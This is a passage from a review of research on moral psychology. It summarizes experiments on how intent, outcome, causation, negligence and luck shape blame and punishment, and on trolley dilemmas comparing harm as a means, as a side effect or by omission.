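The most serious challenge comes from two preregistered German studies in *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited* (Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2021), which made the fatal and harmless versions much more alike. In one story, an engineer tries to electrocute a competitor, but the wiring fails. In both versions, the wind then brings down a heavy beam, which either kills the competitor or narrowly misses him. Blame blocking did not appear across 1,008 students of law, philosophy and natural science. Among 252 people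 who had never been to university, it appeared in one of the two stories.

| Study | No punishment, harm by chance | No punishment, no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cushman, poppy seeds, first sample | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Cushman, poppy seeds, second sample | 45% | 16% |
| Prochownik and Cushman, poppy seeds | 35% | 18% |
| Prochownik and colleagues, food allergy, non-students | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Prochownik and colleagues, falling beam, non-students | 18.9% | 6.9% |

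The small German sample is not enough to explain the missing effect in the allergy story. The margin of error around its 3.6-point gap runs from about −6 to +13, which excludes the 17-point gap that the American study found for a similar story. Prochownik and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought harder because they typed in a number of years instead of picking from a list. Matching the stories more closely may also have removed a distraction that was present only in the older fatal versions, although they mention an unpublished study with more symmetrical stories that did find the effect. Culture or language might also matter, but they give no clear reason why.

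Blame blocking therefore looks real for American readers of the poppy-seed story but doubtful as a general feature of moral judgment. If the effect is this fragile, the two-process model loses some of its best support. The evidence that causal role matters does not depend on blame blocking, because Cushman's third experiment had the same people rate stories with the same burn. The German result does not support the outcome-only rule either, since students and non-students together gave the attacker an average of 8.0 years if his rival died by chance and 7.9 years if his rival lived.

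### When the harm takes an unplanned route

An agent can also cause the harm he intended in a way he did not plan, which psychologists call causal deviance. In an example from this research, a woman poisons her husband's dinner. The poison is too weak to kill him, but it makes the dish taste so bad that he orders another, and he dies of an allergic reaction to that one. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom (2003), in *Causal deviance and the attribution of moral responsibility*, found in four studies that people blame such agents less than agents whose plans work normally. People also gave less praise for good deeds that came about in an unplanned way. In their last study, the researchers traced the effect to gut feeling rather than deliberate reasoning.

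People therefore care how intent and outcome are connected, as well as whether both are present. But a person is not always excused when the harm happens differently from what they intended. If a man shoots at his partner and kills a bystander, the legal doctrine of transferred intent allows a charge of first-degree murder. Rogers, Alicke and colleagues (2019), in *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, expect ordinary people to agree with the law in their example, where the victim is not the intended one but the bullet kills in the usual way.

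The badness of an act also affects whether people see its result as intended when the result comes about in an unplanned way. Suppose a gunman's hand slips and his bullet ricochets off a rock into the target. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, start from the finding that Americans call such a hit more intentional if the act is immoral. As their title indicates, this difference persists even when the chain of events is absurd.

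An agent can seem less like the cause of harm even when his plan works. Martin and Cushman (2016) discuss Charles Whitman, who had a brain tumour when he planned and carried out an attack on nearly four dozen people, murdering 13. He acted intentionally in any ordinary sense, yet many people feel that the tumour made him do it. Martin and Cushman suggest that lack of control can reduce blame by making a person seem less like the cause of what he did, even when he intended it.

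### Force, difference-making and shared harm

Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, used short animations instead of stories, so viewers had to work out who caused what from the motion. In each animation, one moving figure brings another into contact with something harmful. The paper's model predicts viewers' judgments from two quantities. The first is the force the agent exerts, which indicates how much effort it put into the harm and so suggests what it wanted. The second is counterfactual dependence, or whether the victim would still have come to harm without the agent. The model estimates this by rerunning the physics of the scene with the agent removed. If the victim was already drifting towards the hazard, the agent made little difference, even if it pushed hard.

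The simple counterfactual test gives awkward results when several people contribute to one harm. If a board of eleven directors votes unanimously to dump toxic waste in a river, no single vote makes a difference, because the motion would still pass 10 to 1 if one director voted against it. Under this test, all eleven directors would be blameless.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals*, build on a measure by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that avoids this. A director's share of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before his own became decisive. In a vote of 6 to 5, each director in the majority is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and his responsibility is 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five colleagues would have to switch sides first, so his responsibility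 is 1/6. The river and the director's own conduct are the same in both cases. The researchers found that people assign more responsibility to members who are closer to being decisive, but also consider how important each member seemed to the result beforehand. They studied responsibility for joint results in general, not only wrongdoing.

In an experiment with 1,002 people, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and their co-authors (2022) found that participants assigned less punishment to someone who killed as part of a group than to someone who killed alone. This held for both intentional and accidental deaths, but not for failed attempts. A possible explanation is that when nobody dies, the members have no death to share responsibility for, so each is judged on his own intention. LMU's *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions* reports a comparison that supports this explanation.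 People divided up responsibility for a group assault but not for a victimless violation of a moral norm, though they thought both deserved punishment.

People can also contribute to harm one after another, as when one person's behaviour spreads to others and eventually leads to harm. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* (2026) studies this case and concludes that people assign blame along the causal chain of actions.

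### Norm-breakers as causes

All of this assumes that people first establish what caused the harm and then use that to assign blame. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that many patterns in moral judgment come from such non-moral judgments about cause and intention. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, a 2010 paper in *Mind and Society*, only people's ratings of causal impact predicted how much they blamed the actors. Ratings of control and foreseeability did not. But this correlation could also arise if people first decided whom to blame and then rated that person as the cause.

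*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008) presents evidence that moral judgments influence causal judgments. In its best-known example, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs one. Both contributed equally to the shortage, yet people tend to say that the professor caused the problem.

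Mark Alicke proposes in his culpable control model that people start from a wish to blame and then adjust their view of the facts to justify it. In a test by Rogers and colleagues, 93 students read about Melissa, who hears an intruder and fires at a window to scare him. The bullet ricochets off a beam and misses the man, her neighbour, by less than an inch. One version described Melissa as quarrelsome and widely disliked, and the other described the neighbour that way. On 11-point scales, students blamed Melissa more when she was the disliked one (6.8 against 5.0) and thought she had more intent to injure him (4.7 against 3.2). They also thought she had come closer to killing him (9.5 against 8.0), though the bullet missed by the same distance in both versions.

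The last result is the most informative, because a person's bad character is not evidence about the path of a bullet. The higher ratings of intent are easier to justify, since a quarrelsome person may be more likely to want to hurt a neighbour. A statistical analysis in the same study fitted a sequence in which dislike led to blame, then to judgments of foresight and finally to judgments of intent. The analysis cannot establish that order, because the researchers varied only who was disliked and measured the rest.

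*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not* reports that people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones. They did so even when estimating monetary cost, and even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe offer a less cynical explanation of the pen case. To find a cause, people imagine how things might have gone differently, and they more readily imagine an abnormal event not happening. "If only the professor hadn't taken that pen" comes to mind sooner than the same thought about the assistant. This explanation doesn't require blame, so the effect should also occur with machines. Hitchcock and Knobe found that it did. When two wires touched a battery and together caused a short circuit, people picked out the wire that was not supposed to be there as the cause.

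A third possibility is that people hear "Who caused the problem?" as "Who is accountable for it?" Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue for this in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* (2016). If they are right, participants are judging accountability, and may still see the professor and the assistant as equal causes of the problem.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, compared cases where a result needs two people's actions with cases where either action is enough. Breaking a rule made a person seem more of a cause when both actions were necessary, but less of one when either was enough. If participants simply wanted to blame the rule-breaker, they should have rated him as more of a cause in both cases, so the result favours the account based on imagined alternatives. It does not rule out that a desire to blame affects judgments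 in cases like Melissa's, where dislike is stronger and the facts are more open to interpretation.

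## Why bad outcomes still raise blame and punishment

Hal and Peter drink beer at the same bar on a snowy day. Both drive away drunk and lose control on the slick road. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. When Cushman described this pair in 2008, Hal could expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts, and Peter faced two and a half to 15 years in prison.

Neither man wanted to hurt anyone, and both took the same risk. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone differently because of results outside his control. This is puzzling because most people also believe that nobody deserves blame for what he could not control. But treating the two men equally seems wrong too. Cushman points out that this would mean either fining Peter $250 for killing a child or sending Hal to prison for hitting a tree.

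The law can punish the less malicious of two people more harshly. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) imagine two brothers, both bad shots. Jon aims at a rival's heart and misses. Matt aims over the rival's shoulder, just to scare him, but hits him in the heart. In Massachusetts, they write, Jon could expect five to ten years for attempted murder, while Matt would get a mandatory life sentence for second-degree murder.

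In Cushman's story experiments, the outcome explained 22% of the variance in blame and 20% in punishment. The participants had nothing at stake, so researchers have also studied punishment in games played for money.

### Punishing with real money

In a typical game, one player divides a sum of money, and a partner responds by adding to or subtracting from that player's share. The division is usually exactly what the first player chose, so nobody can tell whether a partner who responds harshly is reacting to the choice or the result.

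Cushman and colleagues used dice to separate intent from outcome. An allocator has $10 to split with a partner and chooses one of three dice to roll. With Die A, the allocator keeps all $10 on a roll of 1 to 4, each player gets $5 on a 5, and the partner gets all $10 on a 6. Die B usually produces an even split, and Die C usually gives everything to the partner. The choice of die shows what the allocator is trying to do, but any die can produce any of the three splits.

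The partner could raise or lower the allocator's payoff by up to $9, at no cost to himself. He committed in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and split, a procedure economists call the strategy method. The experimenters carried out his response in only one game in ten, and both players knew this, so the allocator had little reason to choose a fair die out of fear of punishment.

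Thirty pairs played this version. On average, partners' responses were $4.29 harsher after a selfish split than after an even one, and $1.47 harsher when the selfish die was chosen than when the fair die was. Eleven partners responded to the result alone, 14 to both the result and the choice of die, and none to the choice alone. The other five added $9 whatever happened.

Part of the reaction to the split had nothing to do with blame. In a control version, the allocator had to roll a single die that made all three splits equally likely. Partners still responded $2.17 more harshly to a selfish split, apparently to even out the money. The remaining $2.12 of the $4.29 difference depended on the allocator having some control.

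| What partners reacted to | Reduction in the allocator's payoff |
|---|---|
| Choosing the selfish die | $1.47 |
| An unequal split, even by pure chance | $2.17 |
| A selfish split from a die the allocator chose | $2.12 |

These amounts add up to about $5.80. In a third version, the allocator simply chose the split, and partners responded $5.77 more harshly to a selfish split than to an even one.

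The result therefore mattered more than the choice of die, but the margin is much smaller when the effect of evening out the money is excluded ($2.12 against $1.47). The extra $2.12 is also evidence against an outcome-only rule, because both players end up with the same money whether or not the allocator had a choice. Partners rewarded a generous split by about $2.50, and by just as much when it came about by pure chance. Choosing the generous die earned the allocator no significant reward.

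*The Road to Hell* (Charness and Levine, 2004) reports a wage game played by 244 students. A student playing a firm had $12 and paid a worker either $4 or $8, and then a coin toss raised or lowered the worker's pay by $2. A worker could thus end up with $6 from a generous firm with bad luck or a stingy firm with good luck. The worker could then spend $1 to add $4 to the firm's money or take $4 away, or do nothing.

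In the first version, the generous firm had less money left than the stingy one, so workers might have been kind to it only to make the payoffs more equal. Charness and Levine therefore ran a second version in which the firm had $8 and the worker $6 in both cases. Workers still treated the firm that had tried to pay the high wage much better, which they would not have done if they had responded only to outcomes. In the published version of the study, *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, Charness and Levine (2007) conclude that punishment and reward depended strongly on the wage the firm chose and more modestly on the coin toss.

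The two games give conflicting results on whether intent or outcome matters more. Schächtele, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2011), in *Beyond Outcomes*, tried to find out why by combining features of both. A "selector" chose one of three wheels of fortune to divide 30 tokens. A responder who had seen the choice and the result could then pay one token to add three to the selector's total or subtract three from it. Responders took about four more tokens from selectors who chose the stingy wheel than from those who chose the fair one. They took only about one more when the split itself was stingy, and that difference was not statistically significant.

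The results may disagree because the games differ in how much choice and luck can change the payoffs, although the wheels don't fit this explanation. In the wage game, the firm's choice and the coin toss each change the worker's pay by $4. In the dice game, a selfish split gives the partner $5 less than an even one, while choosing the selfish die lowers his average share by only about $2.50, if the fair die favours neither player. The outcome therefore changes the partner's share by about twice as much as the choice does. The ratio is the same for the wheels, but there the choice mattered more.

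Schächtele and colleagues suspect the strategy method instead, because someone planning for nine hypothetical cases may think differently from someone who has just lost money. Their data support this only weakly. After the real game, all 16 participants gave hypothetical responses to all nine combinations. The average responses resembled those in the real game, and this time both choice and result had significant effects. The real game also had only eight responders, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable reaction to the result.

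Even so, the games show that people act on both intent and luck when real money is involved, and in two of the three games they paid to do so. But the punisher in these games is also the victim, unlike a juror or someone reading a story. A person who has just lost $5 may care more about the loss than a bystander would.

### Judging the lucky and the unlucky together

People who hear about Peter usually don't hear about Hal. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested whether outcomes still affect people's judgments when they consider both cases. In their story, a mother tells her two-year-old son to wait beside a full bathtub and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each read about one mother. In another, 95 people read about both. The table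 gives the effect of the death in standard deviations.

| Question | Judged separately | Judged together | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blameworthiness | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

(The effects on permissibility were not statistically significant.)

A second story is about a toymaker who uses paint from a company that has had problems with lead, and does not test it. In one version the paint is safe, and in the other, three children die. The outcome's effect on punishment was 1.07 when people judged only one version and 0.64 when they judged both. Of those who judged both, 89% rated the two toymakers equally wrong and 83% rated them equally blameworthy, but only 55% gave them the same punishment.

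Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck hardly arises for wrongness and blame, because few people share the intuition behind it. But the percentages make the effect look weaker than the averages do. In the toymaker story, the average effect on blameworthiness fell only from 0.33 to 0.30 when people judged both men, so the minority who distinguished between them must have given them quite different ratings. Judging both men together may also push people towards consistency, since they can see that only the ending differs.

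The wording of the question may matter too. Cushman had found that judgments of blame resemble judgments of punishment, but in Kneer and Machery's study they resembled judgments of wrongness. Cushman suggested to Kneer and Machery that the results differed because he had asked about "blame" and they had asked how "blameworthy" the person was.

The effect of outcomes on punishment is harder to dismiss as a mistake than their effect on blame, because many people evidently believe, on reflection, that outcomes should affect punishment. In a separate experiment, 121 people considered the principle without a story. About three quarters agreed that two people who differ only in luck are equally blameworthy, but just over half agreed that they deserve equal punishment.

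### How a death makes someone seem careless

To find out why the drowning changed judgments when each person judged only one mother, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about either Anna's or Beth's state of mind and the danger to the child. People did not think Anna knew or believed more about the danger than Beth did, but they agreed more strongly that Anna should have realised an accident was likely (5.72 against 5.18 on a seven-point scale). They also put the probability of an accident at 59% for Anna and 47% for Beth, though both mothers did the same thing.

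This resembles hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was after learning that it happened. On this account, a drowning makes the accident seem more probable, so leaving the room seems more negligent and the mother seems more to blame. Kneer and Machery regard this as a mistake because, they argue, negligence in both law and ordinary morality depends on the risk at the time of the act, not on how the risk looks afterwards.

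It is sometimes reasonable, however, to learn from results. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a driver was slightly drunk, with a 1% chance of crashing, or very drunk, with a 10% chance. If the driver crashes, the probability that he was very drunk rises from 50% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. If he gets home safely, it falls to 48%. The observer would therefore be right to think worse of a driver who crashed. But if she already knows that two drivers drank the same amount and drove the same way, she learns nothing more about their carelessness when one of them crashes.

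Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, think many apparent effects of outcome are due to perceived negligence. They argue that people assume an accident was due to carelessness unless they learn otherwise, and assume greater carelessness when the result is worse. Cushman doesn't say in his story whether Jenny took precautions, so readers who learn that she burned her partner by accident may reasonably think she should have asked the teacher or made sure her partner wore gloves.

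They tested this with a story that Mark Alicke and Teresa Davis had used in 1989. Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs and gets his gun. He sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom, fires and kills a man named Lawrence Drake. In one version Drake is a burglar, and in the other he is an innocent friend of the family. In the 1989 study, average blame on a scale from 0 to 10 was 3.61 when Drake was a burglar and 5.78 when he was innocent. Punishment rose from 2.53 to 4.53.

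In the first experiment by Nobes and colleagues, Garmess had either a gun or a baseball bat, and 300 mostly British participants also rated how negligent he had been. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. The table shows how many points Drake's innocence added to each judgment and how much of that increase perceived negligence accounted for.

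| Judgment | Total increase | Through perceived negligence | Remaining direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.31 |
| Blame | 1.12 | 1.68 | −0.59 |
| Wrongness | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.22 |

(Perceived intention accounted for a tiny further part.)

The direct effects on punishment and wrongness were not significant. The direct effect on blame was significant but negative, so people who thought Garmess equally negligent blamed him slightly less for killing the friend than for killing the burglar.

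### What negligence does not explain

A man dies in both versions of that story, which limits how much the outcome can affect judgments. Nobes and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 241 people, comparing a version in which the friend dies with one in which a burglar escapes unhurt. Perceived negligence again had a large effect on all three judgments, but the outcome now also had a strong direct effect on punishment. The two versions also differ in whether the visitor is guilty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harm.

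In *They should have known better*, Nobes and Martin (2022) avoided that problem with a story about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves that hides either sticks or two children. Only 3% of participants sentenced the driver to jail if she hit sticks, but 80% did if she hit the children. They also varied whether the story described her as reckless, negligent or careful. Most people chose a heavy punishment only when she had been negligent and the result was bad.

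Kneer and Machery found a similar difference between the questions in their toymaker story. Once they controlled for perceived negligence and probability, the children's deaths no longer had a significant effect on wrongness or blame, but they still had a strong effect on punishment. (In the bathtub story, some direct effect on wrongness may also have remained.)

The remaining effect on punishment does not by itself prove that people respond directly to harm. The researchers could account only for the factors they measured, and one question about negligence measures a person's view imperfectly. But poor measurement should have left an effect on blame as well, because the same people answered the same question. The difference between punishment and blame suggests that the outcome has some further influence on punishment, as the two-process model predicts. The results for blame fit that model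 less well.

The negligence account also does little to explain why outcomes affect blame for deliberate harm. In Cushman's experiment, the outcome changed blame for Jenny's deliberate attempts about as much as for her accidents, but people would not call a successful attacker more careless than an unsuccessful one. Perhaps people take success as a sign of greater determination, but these experiments did not test that.

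In the dice game, the partner knows which die the allocator chose and what the odds were, so the partner learns nothing more from the roll about how selfish or careless the allocator was. Partners still took an extra $2.12 when the result was selfish. Neither hindsight about the odds nor an inference about carelessness easily explains that.

### Whether people blame first

Alicke's culpable control model reverses the order: Drake's innocence makes people want to condemn Garmess, and they then call him negligent to justify condemning him. Mediation analysis cannot show which order is right, because perceived negligence and blame would rise together in either case. In the bathtub experiment, people gave their moral judgment before they answered the questions about negligence and probability, so they could have used those answers to justify it.

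Other details of these studies fit the model less well. Someone looking for reasons to condemn Anna could have said that she knew the danger, a more serious charge than negligence, but people attributed no more knowledge to her than to Beth. In the leaf-pile study, the researchers varied how careful the driver was, so participants could not have simply invented her negligence as an excuse. If the children's deaths were enough to produce the desire to punish, we would expect most people to have given the careful driver a heavy sentence too.

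Another objection, from Kupfer and colleagues' 2026 review, is that a wish to blame may not explain why outcomes affect blame and punishment but not wrongness. But when people judged one mother at a time, the drowning raised ratings of wrongness at least as much as ratings of blameworthiness, which weakens this objection.

Some evidence also supports Alicke's view. Nobes and colleagues describe an experiment by Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis (2004) in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out. The startled visitor falls down the stairs and dies. Participants still blamed Garmess slightly more if the visitor was innocent, although it is hard to see how he was careless. Blaming first may therefore explain a small part of the effect, and it may matter more when observers already dislike the person, as in the story of Melissa and her neighbour.

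Severity has a modest influence on blame. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from 2000 by Jennifer Robbennolt, who found an average correlation of 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, which means severity accounts for about 3% of the variance. Cushman's 22% is much larger, partly because it is based on each story's average rating, not on individual ratings.

### Punishment as a lesson

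Punishing accidents can also be useful. Cushman and colleagues suggest that it is worth teaching a lesson to someone who harms others by accident if they are likely to meet again and the person can avoid repeating the harm. If Hal's friends never mention his driving, he may drive the same way again. A penalty gives him a reason to take more care, whatever he intended.

This would explain why partners in the dice game took the extra $2.12 only when the allocator had some control, since nobody can learn to roll an unweighted die better. It might also explain why control made no difference to rewards for generous splits, because there was no behaviour to correct. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arunima Sarin and Fiery Cushman in connection with a similar idea, that people condemn accidental harm because whoever caused it could and should have been more careful.

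Partners in the dice game had no chance to teach anyone anything, because they played only once and anonymously. Cushman and colleagues reply that people may have acquired the habit of punishing bad outcomes in ordinary life, through experience, culture or evolution, and brought it into the laboratory. That is possible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute with a one-off game.

*To Punish or to Leave* describes a more specific test, an adaptation of the dice game in which some partners could punish or reward the person who rolled, while others could only choose whether to play the next round with the same person or somebody new. The researchers predicted that the result of the roll would affect punishment but that leaving would depend only on intent. The other player learns nothing from being left, and his choice of die predicts what he will do next better than the roll does.

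People might also focus on results because others can lie about their intentions. Schächtele and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which responders could no longer see which wheel the selector had chosen. The selector told them after the spin and could lie. Selectors chose the stingy wheel 104 times out of 128 but admitted to a stingy choice only 19 times. Responders doubted the selector's claim in 62.5% of cases, and they treated a selector who claimed to have chosen the generous wheel worse than one who claimed to have chosen the fair one. Their reaction to the results did not differ significantly from that of responders in the first experiment. They mostly became suspicious of stated good intentions instead of giving more weight to outcomes.

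### Judges and ways to reduce the effect

Courts usually see only the cases in which something went wrong, so jurors and judges are like people who read about Anna but not Beth. Training may not prevent the outcome from influencing their judgment. Kneer and Machery cite a 2017 survey in which Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde studied how outcomes affect professional judges' conclusions about a defendant's state of mind.

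Asking people to imagine another ending may reduce the effect of outcomes on their judgments. In one of Kneer and Machery's experiments, 140 people read about a toymaker and judged him twice, once assuming that children died and once assuming that nobody was harmed. Most gave the same answer both times about wrongness and blame, though the outcome still had a large effect on punishment. Thinking analytically may also help. Kneer and Machery cite a 2009 study by Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman in which luck had a smaller effect on people prompted to think analytically than on people prompted to rely on intuition.

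These methods can correct a judge who misremembers how large a risk looked at the time. But they will not change the mind of someone who knows that Hal and Peter were equally careless and still believes Peter should go to prison for longer.

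## Trolley dilemmas and harm as a means, a side effect or an omission

Hal and Peter took the same risk and got different results. Trolley dilemmas instead keep the number of deaths the same and vary how the agent's plan leads to a death. In a typical case, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one other person. The philosopher Philippa Foot described an early version in 1967, and psychologists later turned such cases into vignettes.

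The three best-known versions of the trolley dilemma are called switch, footbridge and loop. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) describes an example of each. In the switch case, Denise is on a train whose driver has fainted, and she can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, Frank is standing above the track next to a large man with a backpack. Only a heavy weight will stop the train, so Frank can save the five by shoving the man in front of it. In the loop case, Ned can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track for a short stretch, where it will hit a heavy man and slow down enough for the five to get away.

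All three agents know that acting will kill one person and save five, but their plans differ. Denise's plan, like the dentist's, would work without the harm, since turning the train onto an empty side track would also save the five. Frank and Ned could save nobody without the man's body in the way. The collision that kills him is therefore a means of saving the five, while the death Denise causes is a side effect. Trolley researchers often call harm used as a means "intended", even if Frank and Ned bear the man no ill will.

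An outcome-only rule has to give all three acts the same verdict, because each ends with one person dead and five alive.

### Why switch against footbridge is a poor test

In a comparison of 2,646 people who each judged one case, 89% of those given Denise's case said it was permissible for her to turn the train, while 11% of those given Frank's case said it was permissible for him to shove the man.

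This gap of 78 percentage points is strong evidence that people care about more than the number of deaths, but it doesn't show what else they care about. Frank uses the man as a means, but he also touches him and pushes him with his own muscles. Denise redirects a threat that already exists, whereas the man on the footbridge is in no danger until Frank pushes him. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

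In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used pairs of stories that differ in only one respect. In four of the stories, a boxcar rolls towards five people.

| Agent | What he does | The man's death | Touches the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Pushes a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path | Means | Yes |
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge | Means | No |
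| Dennis | Pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and also drops the man in front of it | Side effect | No |
| Jeff | Leaves alone a lever that would stop the man from dropping | Means | No |

Comparing Frank with Evan tests whether physical contact matters, and comparing Evan with Dennis tests whether it matters that the death is a means. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests whether people judge an act differently from an omission, which is a failure to do something one could have done. Cushman and his co-authors wrote six pairs of stories for each comparison, with scenarios that included a pond, a burning building and a shark attack.

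The analysis covered 332 people who had completed the whole test on a website. Participants rated each agent's conduct on a scale from 1 ("Forbidden") through 4 ("Permissible") to 7 ("Obligatory"). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed significantly in the expected direction. Afterwards, participants saw some of the pairs again and had to explain why they had rated one story more harshly than the other.

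| What people judged more harshly | Average gap | Range across six pairs | Adequate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act, compared with an omission | 0.89 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 81% |
| Harm as a means, compared with a side effect | 0.46 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 32% |
| Harm by contact, compared with no contact | 0.47 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 60% |

(The average gaps are worked out from the figures for individual pairs.)

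The difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is real but usually small. Five of the six pairs of stories showed a gap of half a point or less, and the sixth, about a fire, raised the average. The same people rated all the stories, so some may have noticed what varied between them.

### What people could explain

For an explanation to count as adequate, participants only had to mention a factual difference between the two stories that could account for their ratings. Most did this for acts and omissions, but fewer than a third did for means and side effects. In 22% of the explanations for means and side effects, participants said they didn't know how to justify their answers. In 17%, they denied that there was any moral difference between the stories, although they had just rated them differently.

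Some participants gave reasons that did not fit the stories. They claimed to have clicked the wrong button, or they assumed the victim might survive when the text said he would not. Cushman and colleagues think many of these explanations were made up on the spot, because people offered them almost three times as often when comparing means with side effects as when comparing acts with omissions. Random mistakes should have been equally common in every kind of pair.

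People could usually see that contact had influenced them, but many did not want to defend it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". Participants denied any moral difference in 13% of explanations involving contact, but in only 2% of those involving acts and omissions.

People's judgments can therefore follow a distinction they cannot state, or one they reject once they notice it. Asking people which rules they follow would miss much of what influences their judgments. The study provides weaker evidence about whether people reason consciously from the distinctions they can state, since they may have worked out those distinctions only when asked.

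### The loop cases

Hauser and his co-authors tried to isolate the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect by comparing Ned with Oscar. Both agents kill one man by throwing a switch, and neither touches anyone. Ned needs the man's body on the side track to slow the train. Oscar's side track has a heavy object that will slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it, so Oscar's plan would work even if the man weren't there.

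Among 2,612 people who each judged one of the two cases, 56% said it was permissible for Ned to throw the switch and 72% said it was permissible for Oscar. The difference in the agent's plan thus changed the share who found the act permissible by 16 percentage points, even though the switch moved the same way and the same number of people died.

Ordering the four cases gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between switch and footbridge comes from using a person as a means.

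| Step | Approval | Drop | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise to Oscar | 89% to 72% | 17 points | A more complicated track, a heavy object and a bystander instead of a passenger |
| Oscar to Ned | 72% to 56% | 16 points | The man becomes the means |
| Ned to Frank | 56% to 11% | 45 points | Shoving instead of a switch, and a new threat instead of a redirected one |

By this calculation, using the man as a means accounts for only about a fifth of the drop. The shares would change if the factors strengthen one another, as later experiments suggest. Comparisons between stories also require caution, because approval fell as much from Denise to Oscar as from Oscar to Ned, even though Denise and Oscar both cause a death as a side effect.

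The difference between judgments of Ned and Oscar appeared in all 16 subgroups large enough to test, which were defined by sex, age, education, religion and whether people had studied moral philosophy. This shows that the pattern is widespread among English speakers, the only people in the sample. Visitors to the website came from 120 countries, but most were American.

When people judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers, perhaps because the two stories look so similar that different verdicts seem inconsistent. The researchers therefore showed the other story to people who had condemned Ned or approved of Oscar, after an average gap of 20 weeks. Of the 207 who replied, 33% condemned Ned and approved of Oscar. Many of their explanations were blank or relied on added assumptions. Of the 23 the researchers could assess, only three gave an adequate reason.

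For the Denise and Frank dilemmas, 30% of the explanations that could be assessed were adequate. The figure was 27% among people who had not read any moral philosophy and 41% among those who had, so most people in both groups failed to explain their judgments adequately.

### Pushing, touching and personal force

The 2006 experiment treated contact as one factor, but shoving someone involves touching him, standing close to him and exerting force. Greene, Cushman and colleagues separated these three factors in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009). They introduced the term "personal force" for force that the agent's own muscles generate and that strikes or moves the victim. Someone who pushes a man with a long pole uses personal force without touching him, while someone who opens a trapdoor under a man at arm's length is close to him but uses no personal force.

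Greene and colleagues' first two experiments showed that personal force affects judgment separately from touch and distance. The other two varied both personal force and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The effect of personal force depended entirely on whether the harm was a means. People judged Joe harshly if he pushed a man off the bridge to stop the trolley. They were more lenient, The Psychologist reports, if he knocked the man off while trying to reach a switch or killed him by diverting a trolley. The researchers concluded that "something special happens when intention and personal force co-occur".

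This interaction would explain why so few people approve of the footbridge killing, which uses the victim as a means and involves a push. It would also make the steps in the table above misleading, because if a push adds to condemnation only when the victim is a means, neither factor has a fixed share of the 78 points.

Two pairs of scenarios from the 2006 study do not fit this easily. Both are about a fire and compare harm by contact with harm without it. Contact made a difference of 0.24 points when the harm was a means and 0.37 when it was a side effect, so it mattered at least as much for side effects, where the interaction predicts no effect. These figures do not refute the finding, because contact is not the same as personal force and both differences are small. But they suggest that something about the trolley stories may contribute to it. It is also unclear exactly what counts as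 personal force. Greene and his co-authors asked whether throwing or pulling someone counts in the same way as pushing him.

Adam Feltz and Joshua May (2017) addressed the mixed results in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). They found that people tended overall to judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. The size of this difference depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact. This fits the modest gap between Ned and Oscar, whose cases involve no such contact, and the much larger gap between Denise and Frank.

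### Replications across countries

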